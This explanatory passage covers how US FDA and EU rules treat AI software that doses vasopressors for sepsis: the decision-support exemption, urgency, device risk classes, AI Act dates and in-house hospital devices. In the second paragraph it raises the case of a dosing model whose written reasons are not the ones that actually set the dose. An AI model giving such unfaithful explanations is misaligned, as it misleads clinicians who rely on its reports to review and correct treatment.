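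The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. A 2016 law exempts decision-support software that meets several conditions. One is that health professionals must be able to review the basis of each recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA reasoned that doctors don't have time for this review when a decision is urgent. It therefore treats software for time-critical decisions, such as sepsis alarms, as a device. A January 2026 revision relaxed the approach to some other software, such as programs that offer a single recommendation, but urgency still counts against an exemption.

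SepsisAgent's prompt describes sepsis as a medical emergency, which makes it harder for its developers to argue that four hours between decisions is enough time for a review. Reading the written analysis also doesn't count as reviewing the basis of the recommendation if the stated reasons aren't the ones that determined the dose. The exemption also excludes software that analyses patterns or signals from monitoring equipment, which could include a student model that reads repeated measurements from a bedside monitor.

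In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation already applies to software that guides treatment. The risk class depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do, and software that doses vasopressors would probably fall into one of the two highest classes. An independent body would then have to assess it before sale, and this requirement would also make it high-risk under the AI Act. The Act, as passed in 2024, applies its high-risk requirements to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as 2 August 2028, so developers need to check which date the amended law sets.

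A European hospital that trains a student model for its own patients may not need this outside assessment. The Medical Device Regulation lets hospitals make and use their own devices if no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs. They must still document the design, review experience from clinical use and correct faults. They must not transfer the device to another institution.
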